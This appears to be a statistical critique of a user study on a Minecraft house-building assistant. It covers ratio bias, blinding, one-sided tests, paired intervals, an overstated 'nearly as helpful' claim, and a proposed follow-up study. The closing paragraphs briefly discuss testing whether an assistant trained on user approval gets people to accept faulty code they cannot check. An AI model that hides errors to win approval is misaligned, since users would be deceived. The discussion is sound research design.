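The analysis also introduces a small error. The researchers divided each person's count with an assistant by the same person's count alone. Suppose every build takes 10% fewer actions than the one before, and the assistant has no effect. Someone who builds alone first and with the assistant last gets a ratio of 0.73, and someone who does the reverse gets 1.37. These average 1.05 instead of 1. Over all the rotated orders, the assistant would appear to increase the number of actions by about 2%. This error biases the result against the assistant, and averaging the logarithms of the ratios removes it.

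### Who knew what

Participants weren't told whether the assistants differed, which is better blinding than in most studies. They may still have guessed which one was human from the way it moved, and the paper doesn't report that anyone asked them. The experimenters were not blind, and the expert knew who the human was.

Participants can't be blinded to building alone, because they know when they have no assistant. They might try harder because no one is there to help, or get bored building a fifth identical house without company. The imitation-trained assistant partly addresses this problem because it was close to a sham control. It built only about 3% of the house in the simulations, and participants described it as no help at all. If participants also used clearly fewer actions with the new assistant than with this one, the mere presence of a helper could not explain the reduction. The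 researchers have the data for this comparison, but the test they report compares the new assistant with building alone.

### One-sided tests and paired differences

A one-sided test checks for an effect in only one direction. With 16 people, t must exceed 1.75 for p < 0.05, whereas the usual two-sided test requires 2.13. The text gives neither the exact p-value nor the average saving (a box plot shows the spread), so a reader can't tell whether the result would be significant in a two-sided test.

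One-sided tests are defensible if a result in the other direction wouldn't matter to anyone, but here it would. In the simulations, one unsuccessful version of the assistant undid more of the house than it built, with a net contribution of −14.4%, and a developer would want to know if an assistant did the same with real people. The 90% intervals are consistent with the one-sided test, since both allow a 5% error on one side, but readers used to 95% intervals will think the estimates are more precise than they are.

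The intervals in the table have another limitation. They describe each average separately, and the claims are about differences. Because the same people rated every assistant, the precision of a difference depends on how the ratings correlate. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two ratings and ρ is their correlation, the standard deviation of people's differences is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

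The 90% intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.68 for the imitation-trained assistant, 0.91 for the new one and 1.14 for the expert. The correlations are unknown. They could be positive, because some people rate everything generously, or negative, because someone delighted by the expert may rate the others lower. The table shows the 95% intervals for three possibilities.

| Correlation | New assistant's lead over the imitation-trained one (1.4) | Expert's lead over the new assistant (0.9) |
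|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.66 to 2.14 | −0.05 to 1.85 |
| 0 | 0.79 to 2.01 | 0.12 to 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 to 1.84 | 0.34 to 1.46 |

The new assistant's lead holds whatever the correlation, since even at −1, the worst case, the interval would run from about 0.55 to 2.25. The expert's lead is probably real, but it could be anywhere from slight to very large. Only the individual ratings can narrow that range, and a table of 48 anonymous numbers would be enough. The documentation of the public code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, describes the recordings used for training but doesn't mention the study's ratings.

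### "Nearly as helpful" and "a sizeable gap"

A figure caption in the paper says that participants rated the new assistant "nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant". The main text says that the assistant "approaches the human baseline", and the same paragraph ends by saying that a "sizeable gap" remains.

The last description fits the ratings best. The new assistant scored 3.1, close to the middle of the scale, and covered about 61% of the distance from the imitation-trained assistant to the expert. The remaining gap of 0.9 points is about 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual rule of thumb. A claim of near-equality would need a margin fixed in advance, and the estimated gap is well outside any margin that seems reasonable, such as half a point. The caption could accurately say that the new assistant was rated much closer to the expert than the imitation-trained one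 was, but only in the loose sense that its gap to the expert was 0.9 points rather than 2.3.

The claim about training methods goes beyond the study's evidence. People clearly preferred the new assistant to the one it was compared with, but that assistant was weak. After learning from 10,000 simulated builds, it had only nine recordings of a human assistant to imitate. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for it, but no setting makes up for missing data. They also left out an assistant trained with RLHF, understandably, because it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

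The study doesn't test the argument about deception either. Participants could compare every block with the blueprint, so an assistant had little opportunity to fool them.

### Which way each weakness pushes

The next table takes the three claims about people separately, because the same weakness can help one and hurt another.

| Weakness | The new assistant beats the imitation-trained one | It is nearly as helpful as the expert | It saves work compared with building alone |
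|---|---|---|---|
| People know the house | Probably understates the lead, since there is less to help with | Unclear | Probably understates the saving, since people make fewer mistakes alone |
| Contrast between assistants | Overstates the lead | Counts against the claim by widening the gap | Little effect |
| Habits from earlier rounds | Unclear | Favours the claim if people learn from the expert how to signal | Understates the saving if people copy good methods, overstates it if they become careless |
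| Ends of the rating scale | Understates the lead, because 1.7 is near the bottom | Favours the claim, because some people could not rate the expert any higher | No effect |
| A single expert | No effect | Could go either way | No effect |
| Building alone is not blinded | No effect | No effect | Overstates the saving if people try less hard alone |
| No measure of time | No effect on ratings | No effect on ratings | Overstates the saving if people wait for the assistant |
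| One-sided test | No effect | No effect | Makes the evidence look stronger but leaves the estimate alone |

Contrast is the only item in the first column that inflates the new assistant's lead, and it would have to account for most of the 1.4 points to overturn the result. That seems very unlikely, because the new assistant also did better in the simulations. It plausibly saves work too, since the simulated builder needed 27% fewer actions, but the size of the saving for real people is uncertain.

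### A follow-up study

A second study could measure the work saved and the gap to human experts. The code and the trained assistant are public, so another team could run it. The design below uses 96 people.

1. Everyone practises on a small house until two consecutive builds differ by less than 10%, with a limit of three rounds. They then build a new house alone.
2. A random half build another new house alone, and the other half build one with the new assistant. The primary outcome is the participant's number of actions divided by the fewest that the house requires. The game already calculates that minimum, so nobody has to build the same house twice.
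3. Everyone then builds two more houses, one with the new assistant and one with a human expert, in a balanced order. They rate each assistant immediately afterwards and guess whether it was human.
4. Eight experts take turns, each working with 12 participants.

The comparison in the second step comes before anyone in the control group has used an assistant, so carry-over can't affect it. The test should be two-sided. With 48 people per group and a correlation of 0.5 between the first two houses, it has 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.5. If scores have a standard deviation of 20%, that effect is a saving of 10%, and the 95% margin would be about 7 percentage points either way. A saving as large as the one in the simulations would almost certainly be detected, and the study would also show roughly how large it is.

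For the gap to the expert, we cautiously assume that the ratings don't correlate. People's differences then have a standard deviation of about 1.46, and 96 participants give a margin of about 0.3 points, compared with almost 0.8 in the original study. That margin applies only to these particular experts. If experts differ from one another by a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the margin for experts in general is about 0.4 with eight experts but more than 0.8 with one, so recruiting more is worthwhile. A margin of 0.4 would be enough to distinguish a gap of 0.9 from no gap. One way to find experts is through Prolific, where *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) recruited human assistants for a shopping task, each of whom completed a single task.

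The main drawback is that seven builds could take two hours, since people who built houses for the training data had finished 80% of a house after ten minutes and 95% after twenty. Smaller houses would help, as would moving the last two builds to a second session on another day.

Comparing the training methods fairly requires more recordings, and extra participants would not help. Researchers could train the imitation-based assistant on 9, 50 and 200 recordings, and test all three versions with the simulated builder first. If the new assistant's lead shrinks quickly as recordings are added, the method's advantage may be that it needs less human data, which would still be useful.

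Testing the claim about deception would require a different task, in which users can't see every error. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a programming assistant whose reward depends on tests the user doesn't see, so it gains nothing from a bug the user overlooks. A study could compare it with an assistant trained on user approval and count how often people accept faulty code from each.
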